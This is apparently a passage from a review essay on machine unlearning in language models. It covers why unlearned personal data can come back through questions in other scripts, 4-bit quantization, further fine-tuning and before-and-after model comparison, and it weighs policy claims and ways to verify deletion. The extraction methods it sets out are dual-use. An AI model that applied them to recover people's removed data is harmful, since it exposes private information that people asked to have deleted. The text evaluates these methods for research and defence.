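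Gupta and colleagues also give no attack success rate for a model retrained without the two authors. Such a model would score above zero by guessing. In their main example of a leak, the unlearned model outputs that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. Without this control, we can't tell how much NPO removed by lowering the rate from 87.5 to 72.8 percent. If a retrained model scored 60 percent, NPO would have removed about half of the effect of training on the two authors, but if it scored 10 percent, NPO would have removed less than a fifth.

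Other examples can't be guesses. One reply reproduced a 27-word sentence about how the professions of an author's parents had shaped his style, and another named the French prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won. The study therefore shows that a model can retain facts despite a high forget quality score, but it doesn't show how many. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes this as the difference between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

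### Questions in another language or script

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them plainly. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (3 percent) counted as leaks. The rate was 10 percent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But this test identified leaks by word overlap with the reference answer, not by the judge. A correct answer in Hindi script shares no words with an English reference, so the zeros in those languages may be weak evidence of what the model revealed.

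Two other studies did find leaks in Hindi. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned facts in English passed the TOFU test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi script. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model unlearned facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer to one of these questions fell from 0.54 to below 0.001, but when the same question was in Hindi script, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Many people write to their families in two languages or scripts, so removing data using only one of them could leave most of it recoverable.

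### Compressing the model

Phones have little memory, so developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called *quantization*. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the model's size to about a quarter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization alone can restore forgotten text. They tested unlearning methods on the BBC articles and Harry Potter novels in the MUSE benchmark. With methods that also protect the model's general ability, models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83 percent after quantization to 4 bits.

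The reason is rounding. Compression to N bits replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. At 4 bits, Δ is 0.1, so the compressed weights can only be multiples of 0.1. If fine-tuning on the private text left one weight at 0.33 and unlearning moved it to 0.31, both round to 0.3, and the compressed model is the same as if nothing had been unlearned. At 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625, and the two values stay distinct.

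Unlearning usually makes small changes on purpose, because large ones damage the model. The standard MUSE settings use a learning rate one thirtieth of the rate Meta used to train its eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, compression restored less of the unlearned data, but the model got worse at other tasks and the results depended heavily on the settings.

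A model that never trained on the articles can still answer some questions about them, so the 83 percent should be compared with such a model's score. In the Oblivionis tests on MUSE news, a model retrained without the articles scored about 35 percent as high as the full model on reproducing the text and 60 percent as high on answering questions. By this rough comparison, 21 percent was already below the proper target and 83 percent is well above it.

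Later work has reduced the problem. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) did the unlearning in an adapter and merged the adapter into the base model before compressing it, which preserved much more of the forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning did. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method after which compressing the model to 4 bits raised its score for reproducing the news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100, but raised its score for answering questions about them from 19 to 29.

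Unlearned data may be more likely to resurface after compression when an adapter is kept separate from its base model, as personal adapters usually are. Khan and Sohel (2026) simulated rounding the adapter's own weights to 4 bits in *DurableUn*. Accuracy on the forgotten answers rose from 0.8 to 15 percent with one method and from 2.8 to 26 percent with another. When they merged the adapter into the model and compressed the result with real software, the answers did not come back.

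Khan and Sohel also conclude, on weak evidence, that 8-bit compression is harmless. Accuracy at 8 bits is exactly zero for every method, even those that removed nothing and scored about 60 percent at full precision, so the simulated 8-bit model had probably stopped answering correctly altogether. Their remedy stopped 4-bit compression from recovering the unlearned data, but it cut accuracy on the data meant to be kept from about 52 percent to 4.5 percent, which makes the model useless.

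Compressing a model can restore data that seemed to be unlearned. A developer can catch this by testing the compressed model, which is the one people will use. Compression cannot restore the data in a model retrained without it.

### Training the model again

Personalized models rarely stop training. In the health study by Geng and colleagues, students' phones updated their adapters every night. If Ana's adapter unlearned a conversation on Monday, Tuesday's update could partly reverse the unlearning, even without an attack.

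*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes several cases in which unlearned information returned after further training. Researchers made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on descriptions of the characters, and the passage came back. In work by Deeb and Roger, unlearned knowledge about business returned after training on other subjects, such as chemistry. The 2026 paper argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared subject, because training on sentences built like the forgotten ones moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten sentences. A person's new messages are built much like their old ones, so training on the new messages could bring back the old ones.

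How much unlearned knowledge returns depends on the text used for further training. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, with enough further training, the knowledge returned under every method it tested. Recovery was strongest when the training text included the forgotten examples, and far weaker with substitutes. *BLADE*'s method, which had leaked almost nothing, also got worse after a single pass over the forget set.

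Some of these tests fine-tune a model on the facts it was meant to forget, which teaches it those facts again whether or not they were still in its weights. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this objection and recommends that testers put as little information as possible into the model. The main test in Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) avoids much of this problem. They gave an attacker some of the removed facts and checked whether training the model on those brought back others that nobody could infer from them.

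Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best control in *Sleeping Secrets*. They trained models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, whose emails Guo and colleagues also used. Further training on Wikipedia text made the addresses harder to recall, but a mid-sized GPT-2 model could still complete 42 of 100 target addresses. They then fine-tuned it on name and address pairs that it had generated itself, without giving it any real addresses, and it completed 63.

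A model that had never trained on the targets completed 13 addresses both with and without the same adapters. These 13 must be guesses, since a work address often follows from the person's name. After subtracting them, the number of addresses that the other model completed because of its training rose from 29 to 50.

The Wikipedia training made the model forget only as a side effect. After explicit unlearning with NPO, the same attack recovered almost nothing more. The count rose from 71.0 to 71.3 at a moderate setting and stayed at 32 at a stronger one. This favors deliberate unlearning, although 32 is still far more than guessing would produce if the control also applies there. The attack also worked much less well on random pairings, so it may do little to recover a door code.

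According to a summary of Deeb and Roger's work on the site of MATS, a research training program, facts that a model learned in a separate fine-tuning phase may be easier to remove than facts from its original training. Tests like TOFU may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is. This concern applies mainly to personal details that a model picked up from the web, because a personal adapter learns its private text by fine-tuning, as the TOFU models do.

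### Comparing the model before and after

Compression and further training can only bring back data that is still in the weights. Comparing versions of the model from before and after the removal can reveal the data even if the removal was perfect.

Suppose a hospital's model gave "4417" a probability of one half after "mum's door code is", and a retrained version gives it one in ten thousand. Someone with both versions can try all 10,000 codes and look for the one whose probability fell by a factor of 5,000. That fall identifies the code and shows that somebody asked for its removal. The new version alone would reveal neither. Exact unlearning can make the comparison easier because, apart from random variation between training runs, the two versions differ only by the removed data.

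There is less published evidence on this for language models than on compression. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that comparing a model before and after unlearning can reveal features of the removed data. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu, Pang and colleagues extracted text after exact unlearning of a language model. *TRACE* (2026) builds on both and addresses reconstructing text removed by approximate unlearning.

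An attacker may not need the old version. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) defines an attack that uses only a model's answers to work out which people the model has unlearned and what it no longer answers about them. The attack relies on the model still having public information about the same people, which makes the missing information noticeable. In a Stanford student project covering 258 models, Mou could identify 99 percent of the unlearned inputs with full access to the weights. This is a minor source, but its result is consistent with the U-CAN recommendation test, where a method overshot the retrained model and so left a trace of the unlearning.

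A company can withdraw the old version from its own servers, but not from people who downloaded it. Grouping many removal requests into one retraining, which French guidance allows, helps somewhat because the difference between the versions then mixes many people's data. An attacker who finds a removed detail has more trouble tying it to one request. Differential privacy, where it is strong enough, limits what either version reveals about any one person, and so limits what an attacker can learn by comparing them.

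### What policy asks of unlearning

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues argue that unlearning cannot do what lawmakers and companies often expect of it. They distinguish between removing the effect of certain data from a model's weights and stopping the model from producing certain content. Policy discussions often treat these as the same goal, but achieving one doesn't achieve the other.

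After a user's data is removed, a model may still produce the same content, because other people's messages may contain the same facts. The model can also infer a fact from other facts or repeat something from the prompt. A model that no longer produces the content can still contain the data, as the compression results show. Cooper and colleagues add that a model is distinct from its outputs, and that the harm often depends on how people use an output. They conclude that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to make generative AI comply with privacy, copyright or safety rules.

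The best reply is that privacy protection rarely comes with guarantees, and reducing leakage still helps. European regulators ask that extraction be unlikely, not impossible. An attacker who has to try ten thousand prompts is less of a threat than one who needs a single question. A patient benefits when a hosted chatbot no longer reveals their diagnosis unprompted, and users who reach the model only through a website cannot compress or retrain it to recover that information. Li and colleagues' results support this reply, because deliberate unlearning blocked an attack that incidental forgetting did not.

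*删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王敏, 2026) describes a team at Hefei University of Technology that trains models to refuse questions about chosen people while keeping their other abilities. Shi Zenglin, who leads the team, presents this as a remedy for people who shared information before they could foresee its use, but notes that a model that answers "I don't know" may only have learned to refuse. When the team pressed its model with leading questions, the model was less able to restate the details accurately. This shows a lower risk of leakage but does not prove that the data was removed.

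Cooper and colleagues reject unlearning as a general solution, while the reply defends it as a partial one, so both can be right. The practical difference is in what a company can promise. It can support with tests a claim that its chatbot is now much less likely to reveal a patient's data, but Gupta and colleagues' results give the patient good reason to doubt a claim that the data has been deleted from the model. The argument for unlearning as a partial solution also depends on evidence that leakage fell, and in Gupta and colleagues' attacks it fell by between 3 and 15 percentage points from 87.5 percent.

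### What a proof of deletion would need

If a hospital leaves a jointly trained model and wants proof that its data is gone, someone would have to show that the removal procedure ran as agreed, that it removes the data's influence, that the other hospitals now use the resulting model, and that no older copy of the model remains.

*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *correctness*, whether the server ran the agreed procedure, from *completeness*, whether the data's influence is gone. Proving correctness does not by itself prove completeness. If the agreed procedure is NPO, for example, a mathematical proof could show that the server ran it faithfully, but NPO left most of the answers recoverable in Gupta's attacks. With exact retraining, correctness nearly guarantees completeness, because a correct run never uses the data.

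They describe four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The operator carried out the agreed calculation, without revealing anyone's data | Whether the calculation removes everything; it is also very slow for large models |
| Secure hardware | A genuine protected processor loaded the expected program | Whether anything interfered while it ran; memory limits rule out many large models |
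| Shared ledger, such as a blockchain | Nobody has altered the record of requests, settings and model versions | Whether the entries were true in the first place |
| Testing the new model | The questions tried no longer bring out the data | Every question not tried, and whether the tested model is the one in use |

The server cannot run the most useful tests, because it never had the data. The departing hospital has the data unless it has already deleted it, but it may no longer receive the model. An outside auditor would need both the model and the records, so the audit would expose private data to another party. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a dishonest participant could use the same tests to find out whose data was in the training set.

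The remaining hospitals can check that the model still works for their patients. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest a drop of more than 90 percent in performance on the departed data as a sign that removal is complete, but this is the wrong target. As in Huang and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, the model should keep what it also learned from the other participants' data. A collapse in performance would mean that the removal had destroyed shared knowledge or left a mark that an attacker could find. Nguyen and colleagues' other suggestion, the distance from a retrained model, is the right measure, but it requires the retraining that approximate methods are supposed to avoid.

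Some schemes let each client check for itself. In *PrivEraserVerify*, Goswami, Islam and Yeafi (2026) have every client hide a faint pattern, or fingerprint, in its updates. After a removal, the client queries the new model and treats the deletion as done if the fingerprint has faded below a threshold. They simulated 100 clients training classifiers for photographs, handwritten characters and chest X-rays, but did not test a language model. Removal took a third to a half as long as retraining.

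The check can confirm that the fingerprint is gone while some of the client's data remains in the model. The scheme adds noise to the remaining clients' updates during the removal, which could hide the fingerprint but leave a frequently repeated name in the model. In a system like Gboard, clipping and noise would probably hide a single phone's fingerprint from the start, so the check would pass even before any data was removed.

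A hospital could get stronger evidence by planting random numbers among its records before training and setting aside an equal set that it never uses. If the influence of its records is gone, the new model should assign the planted numbers no higher probability than the unused ones, and an attack that tries to separate the two groups should have an AUC near 0.5. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, a single appearance in training made a secret number clearly more probable, so this test could pick up weak traces. Because the numbers are kept secret from the server, it could not remove them alone and leave the other records' influence in place. The result would still cover only text that the model learned roughly as well as it learned the numbers.

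The operator could publish a cryptographic *hash*, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight does. The hospital could use it to check that the model it tested is the one the others run.

None of these schemes deals with the old versions that the other hospitals hold, because copying a file leaves no trace. The hospitals could reduce this problem by agreeing before training never to hand out the weights. Instead, they could run the joint model only inside secure hardware, encrypted with a key that expires, and send their questions there. Replacing the model would then put the old version out of everyone's reach. However, the hospitals could no longer run the model on their own computers, and they would have to trust the hardware's maker.
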